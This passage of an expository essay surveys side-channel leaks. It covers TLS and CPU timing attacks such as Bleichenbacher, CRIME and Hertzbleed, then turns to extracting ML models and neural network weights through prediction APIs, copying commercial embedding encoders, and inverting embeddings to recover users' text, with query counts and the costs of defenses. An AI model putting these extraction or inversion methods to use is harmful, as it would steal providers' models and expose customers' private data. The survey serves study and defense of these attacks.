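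Removal also works only where people carry it out. TLS 1.2 remained in use beside TLS 1.3, and a secure server can share its RSA key with a forgotten mail server that still accepts the old method. In July 2026 the IETF forbade RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 as well. Aviram (2026), in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*, gives as one reason that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack "arise every few years" because the countermeasure is so hard to implement. The IETF's *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (2026) sets that requirement for new designs, but a standard does not update any servers. In November 2026, García Escartín observed in *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* that exploitable oracles still appear periodically, 28 years after the first.

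Compression was a much quicker case. TLS once let the browser and server compress data before encrypting it. Compression shortens text by replacing repeated passages with brief references, and encryption hides a message's content but not its length. In September 2012, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME, an attack that exploits this combination. If an attacker can get text they chose into the same message as a secret, the message is slightly shorter when that text matches part of the secret.

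Browser makers and server operators switched TLS compression off instead of spending ten years tuning its code, and TLS 1.3 dropped the option. Few users noticed, since websites could still compress their pages before handing them to TLS. In 2013 a related attack, BREACH, exploited the same leak in that page compression. Website operators mostly kept compressing pages, because stopping would have made them larger and slower to load, and relied on partial measures such as masking the secrets inside the page with fresh random values each time. Removing compression from TLS eliminated the leak there, but sites that still compress their pages have to keep defending against it.

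### When the processor undoes the software

Constant-time code relies on programmers being able to control what leaks by choosing the instructions. Processor design has twice undermined that assumption on a large scale.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next, runs them early, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still changes which data sits in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory, and timing later memory accesses can reveal those changes. Removing guessing entirely would make modern processors much slower, so vendors restricted it in particular places. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) measured the slowdown from these defenses on successive generations of processors. For programs that call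 on the operating system heavily, the slowdown had fallen as much as tenfold, to about 3% on recent processors, because manufacturers had built the slowest fixes into the hardware. JavaScript, the language of web pages, still ran about 20% slower because its defenses remained in software, while programs that mostly do arithmetic lost almost no speed.

Hertzbleed, disclosed in June 2022, was an attack on constant-time code. Modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they draw, which depends slightly on the data they process. A program can therefore run the same instructions and still take different times for different secrets. The researchers extracted full keys over a network from two implementations of SIKE, an encryption method then being considered for protection against quantum computers.

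Intel and AMD did not change their processors in response to Hertzbleed and left software developers to deal with it. Intel considered the attack impractical outside a laboratory. AMD recommended masking, hiding or changing keys often. Disabling the processor's automatic speed adjustment would have worked, but it would have greatly slowed everything else on the machine. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE code, which slowed it by 5% and 11% respectively. Weeks later mathematicians broke SIKE without a side channel, which made the repair pointless but did not affect what Hertzbleed had revealed about processors.

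### Testing for leaks before attackers do

A developer could in principle have found most of these flaws before release. The standard test for hardware is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which Cryptography Research, Kocher's company, proposed in 2011. The tester records the device many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random inputs, and then checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would allow. The statistic is

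*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of recordings. By convention a value above 4.5 in either direction counts as a leak. TVLA tells the tester that some information escapes, without showing whether anybody could use it.

The result depends heavily on how many timings the tester collects. In the earlier example, a server answers one kind of message 1 millisecond later than another, with 10 milliseconds of random delay. After 1,000 timings of each kind, *t* is typically about 2.2, and the server passes. After 10,000, *t* is about 7.1, and the same server fails. The test starts to catch this leak at roughly 4,000 timings of each kind. With ten times the random delay, it would need about 400,000, so adding noise is more likely to hide a leak from a short test than to stop an attacker who can collect many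 timings.

For software, the tool dudect applies the same statistic to running times. Other checkers track secret data through a program and warn if a decision or a memory address depends on it. Neither kind of tool is used routinely. Jancar, Fourné and colleagues surveyed 44 developers of 27 well-known cryptographic libraries for a 2022 paper. The developers knew about timing attacks and took them seriously, but many prioritized other work because they expected protection to take a lot of time. In a 2024 follow-up, some of the same researchers gave six of the checking tools to students and found usability problems in all of them.

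Kario's experience suggests that the developers were reluctant partly because tests were unreliable, not just out of laziness. According to Red Hat's page, his project received its first vulnerability numbers in 2020 but did not get the last major fixes until 2023, because his own test program created timing differences that looked like leaks. The unreliable results made it hard to find the cause and harder to persuade maintainers to act.

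He also found that earlier tests had commonly assumed, wrongly, that each timing is independent of the ones before it. By comparing pairs of timings taken close together instead, he could detect differences of a few processor cycles across six routers and several kilometers. Before that, the general consensus was that a leak of a few hundred nanoseconds was too small to exploit. Red Hat attributes this belief to flawed testing and says that ruling out a leak takes at least a few million connections.

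Official certification does not guarantee protection against side channels. FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires it only at the highest of its four levels.

### What lasted, and four claims to test

| Countermeasure | What it costs | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | A few extra multiplications | Still standard; leaked where the code that removes the random factor was not constant-time |
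| Masking | Work grows with up to the square of the number of shares | Holds if the shares leak separately |
| Constant-time code | Careful programming and repeated testing | The best fix for software that must keep a feature; Hertzbleed got around it |
| Added noise | Slower answers | Attackers average it out; useful on top of uniform timing |
| Uniform error messages | Harder debugging | Timing, timeouts and dropped connections revealed the same bit |
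| Limits on key use | Reconnecting after errors | Made attacks much more expensive; failed where programs resent the same secret |
| Removing the feature | Old equipment stops working | Closed the leak wherever people carried it out |

The table suggests four general claims about leaks. Models differ from ciphers in ways that may weaken some of these claims, so each should be testable against evidence from model APIs.

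1. Noise only raises the price. If a provider adds fresh random noise to the numbers it returns, the number of queries needed to recover the same fact should rise with the square of the noise, while customers get worse numbers. The claim fails if a provider finds an amount of noise that customers barely notice and that puts extraction beyond any realistic budget. Noise that stays the same whenever a query is repeated falls outside the averaging rule and needs a test of its own.

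2. Partial patches reopen. If a provider blocks one way of reading a secret while related outputs still depend on it, researchers should find another way, probably with more queries. In TLS the gaps between rounds ran from one year to ten, so a restriction that has survived for six months has not shown much yet.

3. Removing the feature works but costs its users. After removal, nobody should be able to recover the secret through that feature, and some customers should lose something they can name. The loss should be small where a substitute exists, as it did for RSA key exchange, and large where none does, as with page compression.

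4. A leak must be measured before release. Where a provider has not tested a feature for leaks, outsiders should be the ones who discover them. A provider that reports finding no leak should also be able to state how many queries it tried and how small a leak those queries would have detected.

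## 2016 to 2026: small networks rebuilt from their answers

Before language models, companies sold access to simpler models through prediction APIs. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML let customers upload a table of data, trained a model on it, and used the model to predict, for example, whether a loan applicant was a good credit risk. All four returned a confidence score with each prediction, a probability that served much the same purpose as log-probabilities do today. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other users for each query, so a user who copied the model could stop paying.

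### Solving for a model's weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the scores were often enough to copy the model. Every service they reviewed offered logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w** · **x** + β))), which rearranges to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + β.

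Each score therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and β. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 scores are enough to find them all. Suppose a model has one input, a weight of 2 and a β of −1. It returns 0.269 for an input of 0 and 0.731 for an input of 1. The formula converts these scores to −1 and 1, so β is −1 and the weight is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts and then copied them. Copying an Amazon model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. Neural networks took more queries per weight. The researchers used 11,125 queries to copy a network with 2,225 weights running on their own computer, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

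Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries other attacks need. An earlier method could reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition model, but it needed about 800,000 queries for a model trained to recognize 40 people. Tramèr and his co-authors copied the model first and ran the reconstruction on the copy, which cut the number of queries by a factor of about 20.

Decision trees sort inputs through a series of branching questions, so they have no smooth formula for an attacker to solve. BigML's interface helped attackers by accepting queries with some inputs left blank and by listing in each response the inputs that the tree had used. On a tree trained on tax data, leaving inputs blank reduced the number of queries needed for a full copy from 101,057 to 29,609.

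The team then tested two restrictions, starting with rounding the scores. For models similar to logistic regression, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack without scores. In the one-input example, rounding the scores to 0.27 and 0.73 only changes the recovered weight from 2 to 1.99. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because the attack used scores to tell branches apart and rounding could give different branches the same score. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely undermined the attack on four of six trees.

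The second restriction was to return only the predicted label. Copying a two-class logistic model then took about 2,050 queries on average instead of 41, or 827 for a copy that matched on 99% of inputs. For neural networks, about 108,000 queries per model gave 99% agreement on realistic inputs, and the researchers were unsure whether that would save an attacker any money compared with paying for predictions. Copying was still possible without the scores, but in most of these tests it took 50 to 100 times as many queries.

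### Accuracy and fidelity

Agreement percentages can hide what an attacker has gained. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Jagielski and others, distinguished several goals, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, a 2024 paper by Foerster and colleagues, uses the same distinctions. A copy has high accuracy if it gets the right answers, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. The strictest goal is functional equivalence.

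If the original answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a copy could also answer 90 correctly but make its ten mistakes on different questions, so the two would agree on only 80. That copy would satisfy a competitor who wants a product to sell, but not a spammer looking for messages that a filter wrongly lets through, because the spammer needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter.

### Treating a network as a cipher

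Neural networks are harder to copy exactly because they have hidden layers between input and output. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. In the networks researchers have studied most, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the output changes linearly with the input. When one switches, the slope changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

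A network with one input and one hidden neuron might compute 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1). Its output is 0 until *x* reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An outsider who finds the position of the bend and the slope can write down 6 · max(0, *x* − 0.5), which gives identical outputs and differs from the original only by the same kind of rescaling as in the toy model.

A service that explains its predictions can make these slopes much easier to find. A common kind of explanation is the gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights itself. For a network with one hidden layer, it is a sum of the weights of the neurons that are on, each scaled by its effect on the output. With *d* inputs, a gradient therefore provides *d* numbers about the weights, while a score provides one. Milli and others examined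 this leak in 2019 in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. Their method for learning a ReLU network requires the network to have no more hidden neurons than inputs, as Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*.

In 2020 Carlini and colleagues, who compared networks to ciphers, recovered deeper networks from the output score alone. An attacker who knows the first layer's weights can compute what the second layer receives, then attack the second layer as if it were the first. Power analysis similarly recovers a DES key one piece at a time. The largest network recovered, a digit recognizer with 100,000 weights, took about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, and the copy's outputs were off by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The method required outputs at full 64-bit precision because it relied on differences of around 10⁻¹¹, far smaller than any customer would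 care about.

A bend shows the point where a neuron switches, but not on which side of that point the neuron is active. Each neuron has two possibilities, called its sign, so a layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 quintillion. The 2020 method searched through them. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, replaced the search with a method whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size. The method still needed ReLU or a similar activation function, and the researchers expected the required numerical precision to grow with the network, because rounding errors build up through the layers.

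Progress was slower in practice than this theory suggests. Foerster and colleagues found that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons, for example between networks trained on standard benchmarks and networks trained on random data. According to *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practical extraction from raw outputs was limited to three hidden layers until Liu and others extended it to eight at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. In September 2026 Shen and colleagues removed the need to know the architecture in advance. A wrong guess about a layer's width leaves inconsistencies in the recovered weights, which they used to find the correct width. They concluded that hiding the architecture was not a promising way to protect a model.

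### When the service returns only a label

Returning only labels does not hide a network's weights, although early papers on exact extraction considered it a defense. The label changes at the boundary between two classes, and that boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out the weights from these bends, but finding them takes many more queries than it does with full-precision scores. A choice among ten labels conveys at most 3.3 bits, while a full-precision score conveys up to 64.

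Cryptographers published the first exact label-only attack in 2024, but it took exponential time. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time at Eurocrypt 2025. But in their experiments on trained networks, they used values from inside the model that a real attacker could not see. They also did not run in full the step that matches up measurements belonging to the same neuron, which they estimated would take weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to do that step, which took about a minute instead of an estimated 847 hours in a test with 2,000 measurements.

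*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks without any inside information. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random numbers rather than the images of digits and clothing the networks had learned to classify.

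The number of queries needed rises steeply with depth. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues needed about 21 million labels to recover the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. Recovering 26 of the 64 neurons in the third took another 4.9 billion. Tang and colleagues used 439 million labels to recover the signs of all 320 neurons in a digit-recognition network with about 28,000 weights, assuming that the attacker already knew everything else about each layer and all the layers before it.

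### Convolutions, attention and smooth activations

Until 2026 almost all of this work concerned fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Image-recognition networks usually include convolutional layers, which slide the same small filter across the picture, so measurements from many positions give information about the same few weights. Chen and colleagues used this to recover the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic small image network, from labels alone. The attack took 2.1 billion queries and nearly 13 hours to recover about 2,600 weights. An earlier attack on the same layers that used raw outputs needed about 164 million queries, so withholding those outputs meant the attack needed roughly 13 times as many.

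Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second to answer each query in 2016. At that speed, 2.1 billion queries sent one after another would take more than six years, and at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each they would cost about $200,000. An attacker could send many queries at once, but the provider would then be more likely to notice.

Language models mostly use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. A network that uses them has no bends, but its curvature also depends on its weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used this curvature to attack small vision transformers, which are image models with the same basic design as language models. The attack recovered the directions of a block's hidden weights, and a model with a rebuilt block agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. The attack required 8,193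 queries to the block itself, so the attacker had to choose the block's inputs and read its outputs, which a normal customer of a model API cannot do.

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, usually through several parallel parts, called heads, whose outputs add together. Kim and Kim proved that an attacker who can choose any real-valued inputs and see exact outputs can recover all the heads of a single attention layer. If the layer has *H* distinct heads and inputs of length *d*, their method uses 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries. Eight heads and a length of 64 would take 131,057 queries, or about four per weight. With approximate outputs, the error in the recovered weights stays proportional to the error in the outputs, but no upper limit on the ratio holds for all models.

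In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined recovered weights with ordinary training on the original model's labels. Their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of test images, even though the method had access to the originals' internal values. On much smaller networks trained on artificial data, agreement reached 99%, even when the method got many of the neurons' signs wrong. High agreement on a test set is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has the weights.

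| Work | Target | What the attacker sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Fully connected, 100,000 weights | 64-bit score | Whole network, output error about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Fully connected, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label | Whole network, over 98% agreement |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5, about 2,600 weights | Label | Both layers, weight error about 10⁻¹¹ |
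| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Fully connected, about 28,000 weights | Label, with earlier layers known | Signs of all 320 hidden neurons |
| Hasan and Vassilev, 2026 | One block of a small vision transformer | The block's raw output | Weight directions; over 92% agreement |
| Kim and Kim, 2026 | One attention layer | Exact output for any real-valued input | Proof of exact recovery |

The label-only attacks don't need precise outputs, but they do need precise inputs and arithmetic. Ito and colleagues assume that the network computes with high precision and that an attacker can send any input, because finding a boundary accurately requires very small changes to the input.

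### Rounding the answers

Rounding the answers is an obvious defense against an attack that relies on differences of 10⁻¹¹. The averaging rule doesn't apply to rounding, because the same input always gets the same rounded answer.

In an MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the 2020 attack. The attack succeeded on 8 of 9 small networks without rounding and on none when outputs were rounded to 32 bits. The rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in 10 billion, too little for a customer to notice.

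The students then designed an attack for rounded outputs. It relies on the error in a slope shrinking as the slope is measured over a longer distance. If a service rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.01, a slope measured over a distance of 0.1 can be wrong by up to 0.1, but over a distance of 10 it can be wrong by only 0.001. The measurement must stay within a region where no neuron switches, so rounding protects a model only when it is coarse compared with the size of those regions. Logistic regression has no such switches, which helps explain why rounding to four decimal places did nothing in 2016.

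The new attack worked on all six test networks when outputs had 20 bits or more, on five at 18 bits, on one at 16 and on none below that. The standard for success was generous, since the copy's outputs could be off by up to 50% on average. Rounding to 16 bits changed the outputs by about five parts in a million, which most customers could accept. The students considered 8 bits a safe choice, which changed the outputs by about one part in a thousand. But in a single test on a network with two hidden layers, their attack still worked at 8 bits, with an average error of about 11%, and failed only at 4. Their largest network had about 3,300 weights, so the results don't show what level of rounding would be safe for a large model.

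Hasan and Vassilev saw a similar pattern. Rounding and random noise both greatly reduced what their original attack recovered. After they adjusted the scale of the attack's measurements, the average match between recovered and true weight directions returned to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise, where 1 is a perfect match.

Coarser rounding did increase the number of queries the MIT attack used. On the largest network, it used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 47.8 million at 8 bits, but the 8-bit attack still failed. The students suggested combining rounding with query limits or monitoring, which would take advantage of the higher query count.

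### Training a network to resist extraction

A provider can also try to change the network itself. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented what they called the first defense against this family of attacks. During training, it adds a penalty whenever selected pairs of neurons have different weights:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖².

The task loss measures the network's mistakes, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to that loss. The idea was that two neurons with similar weights would switch on and off together, so an attacker would measure a mixture of them. The defense adds no computation when the network answers queries, and it can be applied to the first layer alone, because attacks have to recover that layer before the others. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

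NC State (2025), where Kurian and Aysu work, announced the defense and quoted Aysu, who named ChatGPT as an example of the neural networks that many companies sell. The extraction attacks had succeeded only on much smaller and simpler networks.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) showed that neurons with similar weights don't always switch at the same input. A neuron that computes 2*x* − 1 and one that computes 2*x* − 3 have the same weight, but the first switches at 0.5 and the second at 1.5. Existing attacks had failed at a later step, when they sorted measurements by neuron and wrongly grouped similar neurons. With a better sorting rule, recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% on six protected digit-recognition networks. The largest relative error was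 about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Wu and colleagues did not extract a complete network, but the first layer was the one the defense was meant to protect. The defense had lasted 14 months. Its 48-hour test had shown that one version of the attack failed, but not which step blocked it. The MIT students avoided this mistake with rounding by designing an attack against their own defense before recommending a setting.

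### How far these targets are from a production language model

The smallest LLaMA model has seven billion weights, 70,000 times as many as the largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020. Even at their rate of 30 queries per weight, extracting a model of that size would take 210 billion queries, and the label-only results suggest that the number of queries needed per weight rises sharply in deeper layers.

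Besides size, the assumptions behind this work are an obstacle. Ito and colleagues list four standard ones: the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and faces a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision. Shen and colleagues have removed the need for the first in fully connected networks. A language model does not meet the other three, since it has attention layers and usually smooth activations, and accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kim and Kim's proof requires arbitrary real-valued inputs, which a customer who sends text cannot supply.

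Depth also leaves some neurons on for almost every input, a problem that more queries may not solve. Tang and colleagues explain that the points where these neurons switch on or off, which an attacker needs to observe, can then become exponentially hard to find. They credit Ito, Miura and Todo with a way around this that uses information from the next layer. Their demonstrations still go no deeper than six narrow layers.

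None of these obstacles protects the last layer of a language model. No hidden layers follow it, so its weights affect the returned scores directly, and researchers have recovered it from commercial models.

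## 2021 to 2026: what embedding endpoints reveal

A chat model's last layer turns the internal vector into token scores, so an outsider who wants the vector has to work backward from those scores. An embedding endpoint can skip that layer and return the vector itself. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built its first embedding models this way. The company further trained GPT-3 models so that neighboring passages of web text produced similar vectors. The model reads a text with a marker at each end, and its internal vector at the closing marker becomes the embedding.

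The API changes the vector in one small way before sending it. According to an archived OpenAI guide, it rescales the numbers so that their squares add up to 1, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Customers then measure how closely two texts *t* and *s* are related by their cosine similarity,

cos(*t*, *s*) = *t* · *s* / (‖*t*‖ ‖*s*‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.96.

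An embedding can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while an embedding of 1,536 32-bit numbers can convey up to about 49,000. The length of the embedding can also reveal something about the model, whatever its values are.

### The length of the vector

OpenAI opened its embeddings endpoint to all API customers in late 2021. In the announcement thread on its forum, *Introducing Embeddings*, staff explained that a vector's length doesn't depend on the length of the text, so it has to come from the model. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) described the models, sold as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, as descendants of GPT-3. The davinci vectors had 12,288 numbers, which OpenAI had already published as the hidden dimension of the largest GPT-3, so a customer could tell from a single response which model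 davinci came from.

The other three lengths also fit. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, had estimated the sizes of the four API models by comparing their benchmark scores with published GPT-3 results, though it considered this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Neelakantan and colleagues then listed the lengths and sizes of their own four models, and those sizes nearly match EleutherAI's estimates.

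| API name | Numbers per vector | Weights, according to OpenAI's paper | Weights, according to EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 300 million | 350 million |
| babbage | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
| curie | 4,096 | 6 billion | 6.7 billion |
| davinci | 12,288 | 175 billion | 175 billion |

The paper calls its models S, M, L and XL, but their search scores match them to OpenAI's ada to davinci. The paper reports scores of 49.0, 50.5, 50.9 and 52.8, and OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* reports 49.0, 50.4, 50.9 and 52.8 for the four products.

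This inference worked because OpenAI had published the GPT-3 family's dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model's width alone doesn't determine its number of weights. In GPT-3's design, each layer has about 12*d*² weights for a width of *d*, so a model with 96 layers of width 12,288 has about 174 billion weights, while one with 48 layers of the same width has about 87 billion. The leak did OpenAI little harm, since its own paper gave the figures within weeks.

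Later models were harder to identify. In late 2022 OpenAI released a replacement, text-embedding-ada-002, which returned vectors of 1,536 numbers, a length that matched none of the four earlier products. Users tried to identify it in the forum thread *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?* but gave up. In January 2024 OpenAI introduced models that let customers choose a shorter vector, so a vector's length may now reflect only a setting. Even the full length is weak evidence of a model's internal size, because one extra layer of weights can turn a short internal vector into a longer one. Researchers have also used other clues, such as cache timing, which led them to conclude that one of OpenAI's embedding models has a decoder-only design, like GPT's.

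### Copying the model behind the endpoint

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector. To copy one, an attacker collects its vectors for many inputs and trains another network to return nearly the same vectors. Each vector gives the new network hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, whereas a classifier might return only one label. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues expected this to make encoders easier to copy than classifiers (*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, 2022).

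They tested the idea on image encoders that they ran themselves. They copied one, trained on 1.2 million images, with 200,000 queries. A clothing classifier built on the copy's vectors was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the original. They copied a smaller encoder with 9,000 queries, and the copy scored 76.9% on one task, compared with 79.0% for the original. The copy did better than the original at recognizing house numbers, 67.3% to 65.1%, so it was evidently a good encoder but not identical to the original.

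*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared the resources needed to copy larger encoders with those needed to build or use them. OpenAI had trained its CLIP image encoder for 432 hours on 592 graphics processors, using 400 million captioned images. Copying it took 54 hours on one processor and 113,000 images. Four classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of those built on CLIP. Copying an encoder that the company Clarifai sold through a paid API cost $16, while using Clarifai's service normally, to train and test the same four classifiers, cost $931.60. Any limit on spending or queries strict enough to stop the copying would also have stopped an ordinary customer.

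Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies of text encoders from OpenAI and Cohere. They collected the encoders' vectors for about 8.7 million web passages and search queries, at an estimated cost of $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. The copies started from BERT, a freely available language model from 2018. Renting a processor to train the larger version cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total.

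The researchers tested the copies by using them to search document collections on subjects from finance to medicine. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Who produces the vectors | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The original, for queries and documents | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| The copy for queries, the original for documents | 47.4 | 51.9 |
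| The copy for both | 46.7 | 47.1 |

On web searches similar to the training data, the gap was smaller, and the Cohere copy beat the original, 71.8 to 71.1. Cohere's model was also easier to copy with few queries. A smaller copy trained on 100,000 examples scored 67.5 on these searches, while the equivalent copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was based on BERT, which would have given their copy a head start. They inferred this from public information. Cohere's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was BERT's, and the model's 512-token input limit also matched BERT's.

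None of these copies contains the original's weights. The larger BERT copies have 340 million weights arranged in BERT's layers, regardless of the original's architecture, and their individual weights don't correspond to the original's. In the terms used for classifiers, the copies have high accuracy and fairly high fidelity but are far from functionally equivalent to the original.

How much a provider loses to such an imitation depends on what a competitor could build without it. Tamber and colleagues cite another team's model, trained from the smaller version of BERT, that scored 55.1 on a related search benchmark, almost the same as OpenAI's 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0. A rival could therefore match the commercial models without copying them. The copy's particular advantage is that it works with embeddings a customer has already bought. A customer who has paid to embed millions of documents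 can use the copy to search them, as in the table's middle row, and stop paying for queries. OpenAI still listed text-embedding-3-large in its API reference in August 2026.

### Recovering the customer's text

Embeddings also leak customers' data. This doesn't expose the provider's model, so Zhou and colleagues class it as a threat to user data, separate from model theft. Companies that make their documents searchable usually store the vectors in a database, often one that another firm hosts. Some store only the vectors because they assume nobody can turn them back into text.

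Early attacks recovered only part of a text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the work back to Song and Raghunathan, who recovered a text's words but not their order. Morris and colleagues rebuilt whole passages in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their method, Vec2Text, guesses the text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference from the stolen embedding to correct the guess over several rounds. In its strongest setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

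The attacker needs the stored vector and access to the encoder that produced it, which for a commercial model means an ordinary API account. Vec2Text also has to be trained separately for each encoder, on about 5 million texts and their embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced a method that works on any encoder without this separate training, and reported a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in emails from the energy company Enron.

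In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested Vec2Text on newer commercial encoders in November 2026. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, and counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original text apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Numbers per vector | Exact recovery, general instructions | Exact recovery, health-related instructions |
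|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open model) | 768 | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The attack recovered more text from longer vectors, but three encoders with one training run each can't show that length was the reason. The lower rates also don't mean that encoders have become safer since 2023, because the texts and the attack's settings were different. Many failed recoveries were still close to the original. The average score for similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 on every kind of prose, so a reader would often have learned what the text was about. Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. The health texts were questions that people had put to chatbots. Such questions tend to use stock phrases, so the 47.4% is weak evidence about medical records. All of these texts were about a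 sentence long, and a vector for a whole page has to represent much more text in the same space.

### What the defenses cost

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of making embeddings less precise as defenses against their own copying attack. Rounding the numbers did not make the copy any worse. Setting all but the largest numbers to zero and adding carefully chosen errors both did, but only because they also made the encoder itself less useful to paying customers. Rounding worked better against the original attack on small networks, because that attack needed far more precision than customers did. A copied encoder only has to learn which inputs belong close together, which is also what customers pay for.

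Shorter vectors have the same problem. They lose little quality: on a standard benchmark, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores 64.6 with 3,072 numbers, 64.1 with 1,024 and 62.0 with 256, according to Dataconomy (2024). The older ada-002 scored 61.0 with 1,536. OpenAI trained the newer models to put the most useful information first, so a customer can drop the end of the vector. With the earlier models, cutting the length by even 10% generally made results worse, according to the archived guide. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* presents the setting as a way to save storage, not as a protection, and customers can still request the full length. Shortening would probably do little to prevent copying, because a 256-number vector that is good for search is also good training material. Its effect on text recovery is less clear, because Elaasar and Lopes attacked only full-length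 vectors.

Random noise may protect stored text better than it protected against timing attacks, because someone who steals a database gets only one noisy copy of each vector and can't average out the noise. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports that noise weakens Vec2Text, but this was one of the paper's reasons for developing a different method. Noise also distorts the distances that search depends on, and a customer would have to measure the loss in search quality on its own documents. The case for using noise to prevent model copying is weaker, because a network trained on millions of noisy vectors will average out much of the error.

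Providers can also watch for copying instead of degrading every answer. Dziedzic and colleagues reviewed five defenses, including one that detects suspicious queries and one that makes unusual users solve a computing puzzle before they get an answer. They found all five inadequate for encoders, partly because the defenses were designed for models that return labels.

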